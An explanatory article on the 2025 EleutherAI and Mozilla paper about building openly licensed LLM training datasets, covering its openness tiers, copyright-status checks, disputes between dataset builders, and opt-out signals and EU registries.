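# "Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training" (EleutherAI and Mozilla, 2025): Its Recommendations and Their Reception

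## What the paper is and what it means by an open dataset

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), by Baack, Biderman and colleagues, gives practical advice to people who assemble the text used to train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, held with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that has published training data and models since 2020. It deals mainly with text that anyone may legally use, change and share. Most commercial developers train on a much wider mix of text, and few still describe it.

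### Pretraining data, and why developers stopped describing it

An LLM learns the structure of language, and gains much of its knowledge of the world, in a first stage of training called pretraining. It learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it in an enormous body of text, the pretraining dataset. Modern datasets contain trillions of tokens, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). Most of the text comes from the public web, and copyright covers much of it under most legal systems. A great deal comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that does not filter for copyright status, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

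Companies used to disclose what was in their training data. When Meta described its first LLaMA model in 2023, it listed 85 gigabytes of "Books" from two sources, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024). One was Project Gutenberg, an archive of books out of copyright. The other was Books3, a collection of pirated books included in the Pile, the dataset that EleutherAI released in 2020. Three authors, Sarah Silverman, Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden, sued Meta, relying on the company's own description of its data. The court granted Meta's motion to dismiss, with leave to amend most of the claims, according to Skadden's *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023). Even so, other companies could see that plaintiffs might use such disclosures against them.

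Litigation cannot fully explain the secrecy about training data. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI gave no details of how it had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. The two best-known suits against the company came later that year. The Authors Guild sued in September and The New York Times in December, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

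Baack and colleagues call the lawsuits one of several factors, and Mozilla's account of the meeting also cites competitive pressure alongside legal risk. EleutherAI gives the lawsuits more weight. Its release post for *The Common Pile v0.1* argued that they had barely changed what companies train on but had sharply reduced what companies disclose. It also reported that researchers at some companies blamed litigation for work they could not publish. EleutherAI campaigns for disclosure and did not name these researchers, but they describe a motive that companies have little reason to publicize.

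Both pressures remain. In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan had yet to decide in the combined cases against OpenAI whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month. Disclosure has not recovered. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they make public, the average score fell 17 points in a year to 41 out of 100. Some of that drop may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter, but companies have scored poorly on training data in all three editions.

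### The meeting and the 39 authors

Mozilla and EleutherAI held the Dataset Convening in Amsterdam on June 11, 2024. It brought together 30 people from open-source AI startups, nonprofit laboratories and civil society organizations, including Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models and datasets), Creative Commons (which writes widely used open licenses) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. EleutherAI presented the Common Pile, the dataset it was then building to succeed the Pile. The paper followed on January 13, 2025.

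The paper has 39 authors in three tiers: four project leads, 13 top contributors and 22 contributors. Thirty-two also appear on Mozilla's list of participants, which includes some people who took part remotely. The list includes no publishers, no authors' societies and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The paper therefore records the view of people who build open datasets or want them built, and several of the datasets it holds up as examples are the authors' own.

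The paper is subtitled "Proceedings from the Dataset Convening", and readers can treat its recommendations as informed professional opinion, but not as findings. Baack and colleagues describe an emerging consensus, present their recommendations as non-exhaustive, and add two case studies based on what dataset builders were doing. They ran no experiment to test whether following this advice produces better datasets. The few accuracy figures in the paper concern EleutherAI's own work on old copyright records.

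### What "open" means

Much of the paper's use to a newcomer lies in its vocabulary, because people in AI apply the word "open" to very different things.

Baack and colleagues adopt the standard for open licenses in Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition*. Anyone must be free to use, modify and share the material for any purpose, "subject, at most, to requirements that preserve provenance and openness". A license may therefore require credit to the author, as the Creative Commons license CC BY does, and may also require adaptations to carry the same license, as CC BY-SA does. A license that forbids commercial use or adaptation does not qualify.

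A work is in the public domain when its copyright has expired, when copyright never applied (as with documents by US federal employees), or when the owner has given up the copyright. Public domain status involves no license, but dataset builders still count public domain text as part of an "openly licensed" dataset.

Open access is a much weaker property. It means that anyone can download the dataset for free, but not that its contents are properly licensed. A dataset is replicable if its builders have disclosed enough about their sources and processing steps for an outsider to produce a substantially similar, though not identical, version. Replicating a dataset and checking its licenses both depend on provenance, the record of where each text came from, when, and under what terms.

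Baack and colleagues stack these properties into three tiers.

| Tier | Replicable | Free to download | Openly licensed, contents included | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | mC4 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | the Pile, Dolma, FineWeb |
| 3, "fully open" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

C4, a collection of English web text from Google, shows how a first-tier release works. Google originally released code and instructions for constructing the dataset, without the text itself. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, later worked from these to publish its own replication. mC4 is a related multilingual collection, also from Google. (The paper's table prints "CR4" beside mC4, probably a slip for C4.)

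The second tier includes the Pile, EleutherAI's 2020 dataset; Dolma, from Ai2; and FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered selection from Common Crawl. The third tier's two examples of full openness are Common Corpus, a multilingual dataset from the French company Pleias, and the Common Pile, which the paper listed as "forthcoming". EleutherAI had already put the Common Pile's completed components and the processing code online but was still obtaining or processing the rest.

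The Mozilla Foundation's page for the paper (2025) presents the tiers as an advance on the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The tiers do make it harder to call a dataset "open" without saying how open it is. But they form a single ranking, and not every dataset fits it. Harvard's Institutional Books, a later release, would qualify for the top tier by its contents, which are all public domain books, but not by its license, which restricts their use.

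The second tier is also less stable than a table can show. Open Future recounts in *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* that pressure from rights holders took the Pile offline after many other projects had come to depend on it. A dataset stays free to download only as long as nobody with a claim on its contents objects, which is probably the best practical argument for the third tier.

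### The license on the box and the licenses inside

The most common mistake about these tiers is to think that Dolma is openly licensed because Ai2 moved the dataset to ODC-BY, an open license written for databases, in April 2024. Baack and colleagues use Dolma as their example of this widespread confusion.

A dataset and the documents in it can be covered by separate rights. In some jurisdictions, whoever collects and arranges existing material gains a right in the arrangement, such as the European Union's database right. The compiler can license that right as generously as it likes, but it cannot license the documents, because their copyright still belongs to whoever wrote or published them. If a dataset under ODC-BY contains a newspaper article, for example, the license covers only the compiler's rights, and the newspaper's rights in the article do not change.

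In its announcement, *Making a switch* (2024), Ai2 told users that the license let them copy, distribute and modify Dolma, but it did not mention rights in the underlying texts. In a later talk, *Building Public Data for LLMs*, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and one of the paper's four leads, counted three of Dolma's four main components as proprietary. FineWeb carries the same collection license, so the same caution applies.

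Baack and colleagues therefore reserve "openly licensed" for datasets in which both layers qualify. Their definition covers everything a developer needs for training, whether or not the official download includes it. This matters for datasets like LAION, a collection for training image models that contains captions and web addresses but not the pictures themselves. An open license on the list of addresses does not cover the pictures. The definition is strict but sensible, since a model trains on the documents themselves and a license covering only their arrangement is not enough.

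### Seven principles, and goals that collide

From the discussions in Amsterdam the group drew seven principles for builders.

1. Datasets should give smaller developers a base to build on, so that a handful of companies do not control LLM research.
2. Builders should explain every step of collection and filtering and share their code, so that others can audit and repeat the work.
3. Rights holders and people whose data appears in a dataset should have easy ways to state their wishes before training and to report problems afterwards.
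4. Datasets should cover the many languages, dialects and communities that existing collections under-represent.
5. The people and institutions who supply the text should get something back for it.
6. Builders should work with organizations that already know the terrain, such as libraries, Wikipedia and Creative Commons.
7. The data should stay usable and accessible over the long term.

Few people in the field would reject any of these. Baack and colleagues expect some of them to conflict, but don't say which should take priority. They treat openness, legal compliance and ethics as separate goals that overlap and compete, and they hold that a project can be lawful without being ethical, or follow its ethical values without fully complying with the law. They give the example of a builder who lets creators withdraw their work at any time, and so cannot also offer researchers a dataset that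 stays verifiably identical over the years.

The builders of KL3M, a dataset made up almost entirely of government documents, exclude text under CC BY-SA, the license Wikipedia uses, even though it is open by the paper's definition. They worry that any individual contributor could still bring a legal claim under the license's terms. Baack and colleagues argue that every developer takes on some legal risk, and decides for itself how much, because nobody yet knows how courts will apply existing law to training.

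An open license also doesn't guarantee that using a work for training is ethical. Kandpal and colleagues concede that an author who chose an open license did not necessarily have LLM training in mind. Most such licenses allow use in media not yet invented, which may answer the legal question, but the license can't establish whether the author would have agreed to this use.

### Two builders with different aims

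In the two case studies, EleutherAI and Pleias differ on what a dataset is for, but both wanted to show that there is enough openly licensed text to train on. EleutherAI meant the Common Pile as an answer to leading companies that had said capable models could not be trained without copyrighted material.

EleutherAI wanted a default training dataset that would not change. If researchers train different models on the same text for years, they can attribute differences in behavior to the models rather than the data. The Pile had partly served that purpose, but some organizations told EleutherAI that they could not use it for legal or ethical reasons, so its successor, the Common Pile, had to consist of openly licensed text. At the time of the paper, EleutherAI had no plans to change the Common Pile after publication. It has since spoken of further numbered versions, but researchers can still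 compare models trained on the same version as long as that version stays fixed.

Pleias wanted a commons more like Wikipedia, which a community of volunteers and institutions would keep correcting and enlarging. It hoped to supply training data for smaller models, for which it saw a market in the French public sector, where the law requires transparency about technology that processes citizens' data. In January 2025 that community had yet to form, and a handful of people were doing most of the work.

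The paper could not yet cite a large model as proof for either case study. Its abstract states that no models "trained at a meaningful scale" on "open access and public domain data" existed at the time of writing. That is wrong by the paper's own definitions, since the Pile counts as open access and EleutherAI had trained its GPT-Neo models on it years earlier. The authors must have meant openly licensed data. Even then, the claim depends heavily on the word "meaningful". They give no threshold for it, and they mention elsewhere that Pleias had already trained models on Common Corpus. The claim dates from January 2025. Developers have since trained further models on both datasets, and those models are now the evidence for judging it.

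## Establishing that a text is openly licensed or in the public domain

Every document in an openly licensed dataset must be openly licensed or in the public domain, so a builder needs evidence of the copyright status of millions of texts. Baack and colleagues describe much of this work as "artisanal" manual labor. Their procedure is easy to describe, but it relies on evidence that is often wrong or missing.

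### What to accept and what to write down

A dataset builder starts with a list of acceptable licenses. EleutherAI, which took legal advice on its list, accepts CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC0 (a Creative Commons tool that owners use to give up their rights), as well as software licenses approved by the Blue Oak Council, which rates them. If a code repository carries several licenses, all of them must qualify. According to Kandpal and colleagues, no widely used license mentions AI, which is partly why they fell back on a general definition of openness.

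For each item, Baack and colleagues advise builders to record the permissions, how they determined them, and the evidence: the web address, the crawl date, the HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends with a page) and the page's metadata. They recommend SPDX identifiers, which are short, standard license codes such as "CC-BY-4.0" that software can compare. They also advise builders to explain why they chose each source and how they acquired it, and to publish the code they used.

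Recording the date a text was copied matters because owners change their licenses. Kandpal and colleagues warn that the license information they collected in late 2024 may no longer match what the sites display. Without a dated record, a dataset builder would struggle to show which terms a page displayed when they copied it.

Dataset builders have followed this advice unevenly. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, list which of the paper's recommendations they adopted and give a source address and license for "the vast majority" of the corpus. But their ten most common license labels include both "CC-By" and "CC-BY-4.0", as well as "Open license", which covers more than 10 billion tokens without specifying the terms. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, follow the advice more closely by giving every document in their German-language dataset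 an SPDX identifier.

### How the checks fail

Careful records are little help if the recorded license is wrong or covers something else on the page. A program can find a link to CC BY on a web page, but it can't determine what the license applies to. If a fully copyrighted article includes one CC BY photograph and credits it as the license requires, the program will count the whole article as open.

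Programs also miss some licenses. Many sites display theirs as an image badge, which a text search overlooks. Other people word their licenses in nonstandard ways. Kandpal and colleagues give the examples "Licensed under MIT-ish terms" and "All rights reserved / CC-BY".

License laundering is harder to catch because the license mark can look correct. It happens when someone redistributes a copyrighted work under an open license they have no right to grant, for instance by uploading another person's documentary to YouTube and selecting CC BY. Kandpal and colleagues call it "rampant" on YouTube. They also removed wikis of song lyrics or transcripts, where contributors had apparently put an open license on other people's words.

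Public domain text has no license to identify it. Libraries and archives can attach the Public Domain Mark, a machine-readable label from Creative Commons, but Kandpal and colleagues found it on only a minority of works. Often the only notice of a work's status was in a website's small print.

Whether a text is in the public domain also depends on the country. EleutherAI applied US law, which protects older books for up to 95 years after publication, whereas European countries generally protect them for 70 years after the author's death. If a German novelist published a book in 1925 and died in 1960, the book is already in the public domain in the United States but remains under copyright in Germany until 2031.

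Pleias works with both systems. Where it could not identify an author, it used only texts published before 1884, which is 140 years before 2024. This allows 70 years for the author to outlive the publication and another 70 for the copyright to last after the author's death. The rule is safe, but it excludes many books that are probably in the public domain.

Dataset builders may not be able to get a text even when its legal status is certain. Many public domain books have never been digitized. Google, working with libraries, scanned a large share of those that have been, but it doesn't give unrestricted bulk access even to the books it considers public domain. Other institutions often require builders to sign agreements that limit how they use the scans.

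### The books whose owners never renewed

The paper's most ambitious project for checking copyright status concerns mid-twentieth-century American books. US copyright used to expire after a first term unless the owner renewed it, and many owners never did. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 books are in the public domain for this reason, but there is no official list of them.

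Baack and colleagues make several mistakes about U.S. copyright renewal. They say that owners had to renew after 20 years, but the first term lasted 28, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* explains. They also give three different end dates, 1964, 1978 and 1989, for the period when books could lose copyright because no one renewed it. Only books published before 1964 could lose it this way, because Congress later made renewal automatic for newer ones.

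A more dangerous error appears in a footnote, which puts any work published in the US before March 1989 in the public domain unless someone registered it within five years. But copyright in works published before 1978 generally began at publication, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Renewal Registration* (2019) provides a procedure for renewing works that nobody registered during the first term. The five-year rule was narrower. From 1978, an owner who had published without a copyright notice could save the copyright by registering within five years. A dataset builder who followed the footnote would include books still under copyright. The Copyright Office's *Information Circular* advises people in many cases to consult a copyright attorney before reaching a conclusion.

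EleutherAI compared the library's digitized lists of registrations and renewals. If a registered book has no matching renewal, its copyright has probably lapsed. Matching is difficult because the lists contain scanning errors and badly completed forms. The Copyright Office also changed its numbering system several times, so two works can share a number.

Some renewal records were also in free-form text, so a language model had to extract the details. EleutherAI tested the model on works whose details were already available in structured form. The model got 96.58% of titles, 97.20% of registration numbers, 90.25% of authors and 87.66% of dates right. EleutherAI reasoned that a renewed book would wrongly appear to be in the public domain only if the model misread both the title and the registration number, because the renewal would then no longer match the book. Mistakes in authors and dates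 wouldn't cause this.

If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of both is 0.0342 × 0.0280, or about 0.096%. Across 424,059 books, that means about 406 protected works wrongly classified as public domain. (Baack and colleagues round down to 0.09% and about 380.)

It is doubtful that the two errors are independent, though, because a smudged or oddly arranged record could easily spoil both fields. If the model misread the title every time it misread the number, the rate would be 2.8%, or nearly 11,900 books. The test works may also have been easier to read than the records that needed the model. But the model read only some of the renewals, so multiplying by all 424,059 books may exaggerate the total. None of these figures includes errors in the original forms.

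By January 2025, EleutherAI had identified about 500,000 books that it believed to be in the public domain and was trying to find copies. These books do not appear as a source in the first release of the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues list books from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, Project Gutenberg, the Library of Congress and a collection of books published before 1929. The last two together supply almost 300,000 books. Any mistakes about copyright renewals therefore did not affect that release, but it lacked a large body of more modern prose.

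Pleias did not try to include works whose copyright was not renewed, saying that it lacked the legal expertise. But its American newspapers, which come from the Library of Congress, run to 1963, and the later issues are generally in the public domain only if an owner missed a formality such as renewal. For those issues, Pleias in effect relied on the library's judgment.

### What EleutherAI kept, and the dispute over two sources

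To find openly licensed web text, EleutherAI used pattern matching to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks. As of January 2025, the search had yielded about 260 million pages and 222 billion words after some quality filtering. The team had not yet established how often the licenses it found were correct.

For the June release, the builders manually checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text among those the program had picked out. They kept the 537 where they could confirm that the license covered all the text, and dropped all other web results. Some domains may have failed only because nobody could confirm the license, but a failure rate of nearly half is still strong evidence against relying on automatic detection.

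EleutherAI also changed its approach to YouTube. In January, it planned to search for videos by the license uploaders had chosen, and it had not yet checked whether those licenses were correct. For the release, it instead hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently published original, openly licensed material. These channels supplied over 1.1 million videos, totaling more than 470,000 hours.

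Kandpal and colleagues wanted to be confident that each source's license information came from the copyright holder. They therefore rejected both YouTube-Commons (Pleias's collection of transcripts from about two million videos) and OpenAlex (a catalog of scholarly documents). Rejecting YouTube-Commons is awkward for "Towards Best Practices", which presents it as a case study. Rejecting OpenAlex affects Common Corpus more, since OpenAlex supplies about 192 billion of its two trillion tokens.

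Pleias sees these sources differently. Langlais and colleagues credit OpenAlex with making a large open science collection possible, because missing license information had previously limited reuse. They kept only documents that OpenAlex listed as CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain. For YouTube, they relied on the site's standardized CC BY option. They concede that no curation method is completely accurate and note that users can filter out any collection they distrust.

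That helps a user who wants to drop OpenAlex altogether, but not one who wants to find the mislabeled papers in it. Langlais and colleagues describe the two sources without discussing whether the uploaders held the rights.

EleutherAI's case is stronger for YouTube, where uploaders can put a license on anything, than for OpenAlex. Kandpal and colleagues cite other work on OpenAlex's inaccuracies but give no error rate, and they relied on another catalog, Semantic Scholar, for the licenses of 6.3 million papers.

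### Stricter and looser rules

In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) set a stricter standard for KL3M, their dataset made up mainly of government documents. They ask first whether a text was free of copyright from the start, then whether it has since entered the public domain, and only then whether its license imposes few enough obligations on users. They accept CC BY only where they can reasonably give credit, for example to a single body such as the European Union. They reject CC BY-SA partly because they believe it would force developers to release their models on the same terms.

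These rules still leave room for judgment. Bommarito and colleagues object that the UK's Open Government License restricts computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, yet they include British legislation under that license. They also report "a significant quantity" of restricted material in Common Corpus, but give no count. They complained, fairly at the time, that Pleias had not described its copyright checks, but Pleias has since published its rules for books and newspapers.

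German Commons relies more on the licenses that providers state. Gienapp and colleagues began with the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus and cut them to 70 billion under stricter license and quality criteria, before adding other sources. They accept share-alike licenses and do not audit stated licenses, arguing that open German text is scarce and that they draw on established institutions such as national libraries and universities. That argument does not apply very well to YouTube-Commons, which supplies 14.5 billion of the dataset's 154.6 billion tokens.

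| Dataset | CC BY-SA text | Main reason for trusting a license | YouTube-Commons and OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Accepts | The rights holder appears to have chosen it | Rejects both |
| Common Corpus | Accepts | The source's metadata, or a library's assurance | Uses both |
| KL3M | Refuses | Legal review of each source | Uses neither |
| German Commons | Accepts | The provider's reputation | Uses both |

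People from EleutherAI, Pleias and KL3M co-wrote the 2025 paper. It recommends that dataset builders record licenses carefully but doesn't settle how much proof they should demand.

### Whether a model can meet the license terms

Even if every license in a dataset is genuine, a developer may be unable to comply with them all. Michael Weinberg raised this problem shortly after the Common Pile came out. He was executive director of the Engelberg Center at New York University's law school when he wrote *Clearing Rights For A 'Non-Infringing' Collection Of AI Training Media Is Hard* (2024).

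Weinberg (2025) points out in *do open datasets matter* that if fair use protects training in the US, developers need no permission, so the license is irrelevant. If it doesn't, they must obey the license, and most open licenses require credit to the author. It's unclear how a model, or a single answer from it, could credit everyone who wrote two trillion tokens of text. He worries that people hear "openly licensed dataset" and conclude they can ignore copyright.

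Kandpal and colleagues concede much of this in their caveats. Anyone who passes on the dataset can give credit fairly easily by keeping the metadata, but tracing a model's output back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem.

When KL3M's builders asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what its license requires, it replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough and that the notice must reach everyone who receives the content. Bommarito and colleagues accept that this reply does not settle the legal question. The credit requirement in Creative Commons licenses applies when someone shares a work or an adaptation of it, and it is still unclear when a model or its output counts as either.

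The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to all the text in these datasets. Copyright doesn't require credit for public domain text, which makes up about 57% of Common Corpus by tokens. Open licenses also let builders publish the dataset itself, whatever courts decide about models. Weinberg himself accepts that such datasets may well be worth building.

He also asks how many wrongly licensed tokens should spoil a dataset, and whether ten would be enough if Disney owned them. No dataset builder has given a threshold. Baack and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbor" that would give organizations time to correct licensing errors before facing legal consequences.

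### A public registry of open works

Each dataset builder now repeats much of this checking. Baack and colleagues suggest that the European Union and public libraries certify which works are in the public domain, so that builders everywhere could rely on those certifications.

CommonsDB, a public registry of public domain and openly licensed works, is a step in that direction. In an 18-month pilot with EU funding, its builders aimed to register five million works and registered almost 6.5 million, according to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, published in September 2026. Open Future leads the project, and its Paul Keller was one of the paper's 39 authors.

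The registry identifies works by the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which anyone with the file can compute using software, so nobody has to assign codes. Each entry links to a Creative Commons license or the Public Domain Mark and carries a timestamp and a digital signature tied to an internet domain.

A signature can show who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. It would be equally valid if a library had made a mistake or a launderer had lied. The registry could still make bad claims easier to trace, and its value to builders will depend on who makes the declarations and how carefully they check. The European Commission is testing in a related pilot whether a repository of such works would let AI developers use text with more legal certainty.

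## Respecting consent, handling removals and setting terms of use

### An open license and the author's wishes

A text can pass every copyright check and still come from someone who objects to its use in training. Most open licenses have a clause on future media, but it is weak evidence of what authors want. Kandpal and colleagues themselves cite the sharp rise in websites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023 as a sign that many owners may not consent.

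Creative Commons, which wrote the licenses, is also uneasy about treating them as permission to train AI. In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), it explains that in many cases the license conditions do not apply to AI training, that in others they might, and that some countries allow training whatever the license. It accepts that people often read the licenses as permission to train, and that this reading follows from how it designed them. But it did not design them with AI on this scale in mind, and not all licensors are comfortable with training.

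Creative Commons considered rewriting its licenses and decided against it for now. The licenses cover only copyright and related rights. Creative Commons' trademark policy forbids anyone to add restrictions to a work and still present it as CC-licensed, which is why dataset builders can rely on the label. The open movement is also divided, with some members regarding any control over AI beyond copyright as a betrayal and others regarding it as essential.

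A dataset builder therefore has to look outside the license for the author's wishes. Baack and colleagues advise builders to respect and record both licenses and preference signals, which are machine-readable statements of how a rights holder wants content used. They don't say which to follow when the two conflict, as when a site's owner publishes under CC BY but asks AI crawlers to stay away.

### Blocking a crawler, or asking it to stay away

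Site owners can refuse crawling by blocking crawlers at the network level or by publishing a preference signal, which works only if the crawler's operator chooses to comply. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a one-click setting that blocks AI bots. The best-known preference signal is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages.

*AIPREF Update*, a post by a participant in the effort to write newer signals, describes robots.txt as "little more than a polite request". The newer signals specify how people may use content once they have it, and site owners must trust companies even more to follow them. An owner can detect a crawler requesting a page that robots.txt forbids, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a company later trained on that page.

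Compliance with robots.txt has been mixed. Two research teams found in 2025 that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). But in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler (*terms.txt*, 2026).

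Baack and colleagues give several examples of tools for expressing more detailed preferences. The company Spawning lets copyright holders register their preferences and AI developers look them up. Creative Commons was working on signals with more options than yes or no. BigCode, the project behind a large collection of source code called The Stack, lets programmers exclude their repositories or have them removed, and verifies their identity through their GitHub accounts. BigCode's process is the most concrete of these, partly because GitHub already ties code to an account, while most text on the web has no such link to its author.

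### How much of the web has closed

The main evidence that access is shrinking comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains in the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma datasets. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service to trace how restrictions had changed since 2016. Shayne Longpre and Stella Biderman worked on both the audit and the 2025 paper.

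In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully restricted about 1% of the tokens in these datasets. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the largest and best-maintained domains it was 20–33%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, though most crawlers do not read them.

In these figures, Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted if it blocked any one of several AI companies or web archives, even if it blocked only OpenAI. Among C4's largest domains, restrictions on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, while those on Common Crawl covered only 13.3%. The Common Crawl figure matters more to builders of open datasets, who mostly get their web text from there.

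Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. About a quarter of the top thousand restricted AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the full million. Common Crawl was blocked by 9.5% of the million. They also sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. By August 2025, domains had barred Common Crawl from the pages that supplied over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024.

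News publishers have gone furthest in refusing crawlers. The IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 publishers by a technical standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3% refused Common Crawl's bot, a larger share than refused any company's bot. As Baack and colleagues had warned, owners who want to keep commercial AI developers out also shut out Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that researchers use, because robots.txt controls who may crawl but not what happens to the text.

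Whether the closures have made datasets worse is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in its 2020 text to 0.26% in 2025, but the share of FineWeb rated educational rose slightly. Datasets like the Common Pile are also less exposed to the closures than FineWeb, since over half of the Common Pile is source code.

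### What happened to the August 2025 deadline

Baack and colleagues expected developers to adopt machine-readable opt-out standards, ideally the same ones, by August 2025 because of two European laws. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online content, a machine-readable notice is one way to reserve it. The AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for finding and obeying these reservations.

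The duty took effect on schedule, but without an agreed standard. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promised to obey robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, shows to be workable. They also promised to obey other protocols once an EU-level process had agreed on them, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

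That process began only in December 2025, when the Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols. The Commission held a workshop on June 2, 2026, according to CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. De Champris's *Copyright & AI* (2026) reports that the participants disagreed and that the Commission postponed the second workshop. De Champris was writing for the blog of a technology trade association, and complained that the Commission had excluded such associations. He rejected all seven protocols under discussion, especially TDMRep, which French publishers developed. The IPTC found a TDMRep file on only nine of the sites it surveyed, so his doubts about it have some basis beyond self-interest. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the main problems with opt-outs.

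The Commission has also considered a central registry of refusals. In July 2026 it published a feasibility study that found one technically possible and proposed a pilot, according to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026). In the pilot, a central search tool would link to industry or national bodies that handle registrations. The registry would identify works by ISCC codes, as CommonsDB does. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains that a rights holder can't attach a new notice to copies that other people already hold, but anyone with a copy can compute its code and look up the current entry. A dataset builder could repeat that check before each release.

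Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* notes that the registry would not decide who owns a work. A false entry could therefore keep usable text out of datasets. STM, an association of academic publishers, objects that the registry would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The study leaves the Commission to decide whether to build it.

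EU opt-outs probably matter less for openly licensed datasets than the paper suggests. A reservation under Article 4 removes a legal exception that builders don't need if a license already gives them permission. Public domain text has no copyright to reserve. The opt-outs mainly constrain people who train on the rest of the web, though builders of open datasets who want to respect authors' wishes also have reason to read them.

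### The newer signals

The IETF's working group on AI preferences has adopted two drafts but finished neither. One defines categories of use, such as AI training and search. The other, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), specifies how to attach a preference to a page, either in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with the page. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the group has nearly settled what counts as training, but its members still disagree about uses after training, such as a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question.

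Large companies have moved ahead of the group. At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a simpler signal by 2027. A site owner can refuse AI training by everyone with one robots.txt entry that names a purpose instead of a crawler. An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal, which has no official standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway, and points out that it has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost all of the search market.

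Under the draft, a general instruction for all crawlers to stay away does not count as a refusal of training, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*. An owner who already blocks every bot would still need to add the new entry.

Still, the signal would fix part of the problem that Baack and colleagues describe, because an owner could refuse training without turning away archives. It could also help builders. Common Crawl keeps dated copies of robots.txt files, so they could look up which refusals were in force when it archived a page, though they would miss any that came later. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports rules for Common Crawl's bot in about 353,000 robots.txt files of sites in an image dataset built from Common Crawl. Its authors suggest that the owners probably refused only after the archive had copied their pages.

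Creative Commons has dropped its plan to rely on preference signals alone. It first proposed a set of signals that AI developers would follow out of respect for shared norms. People it consulted replied that signals without enforcement do not shift power, and it now argues that "conditional access is better than no access" in some cases. It met open knowledge organizations in Chicago in November 2026 to refine a first legal tool, and plans to release an alpha version in early 2027.

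Some supporters of open access have criticized the change. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on open education, argued that the plan was now about "locking down content" and that Creative Commons should be working toward free and open language models. The tool's conditions are not yet known, but if they limit the purposes for which people may use a text, that text will not meet the Open Definition, and builders like EleutherAI will have to leave it out.

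### Removing text from a dataset that others need unchanged

People also refuse the use of their work after a dataset is released. Baack and colleagues advise builders to provide a way, from the start, to request removal, to make it easy for people without technical training to check whether their work is included, and to urge users to work only with the latest version. These steps depend on the records described earlier, because a builder who did not keep a document's web address or another identifier may be unable to find it.

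For openly licensed text, such a removal is usually a courtesy. Creative Commons licenses are irrevocable, so an author cannot withdraw permission from someone who already has a copy under the license. The legal duty to remove text is clearer when the text was never validly licensed.

Each removal makes it harder to compare research done before and after it. Suppose two laboratories want to test whether a new training method makes models memorize less of their training data. If the dataset's builder deletes a thousand documents between the two training runs, the laboratories can no longer be sure that a difference in results comes from the method. A deletion that small would hardly change a model's general ability, but it could spoil a study of whether the model had memorized those documents.

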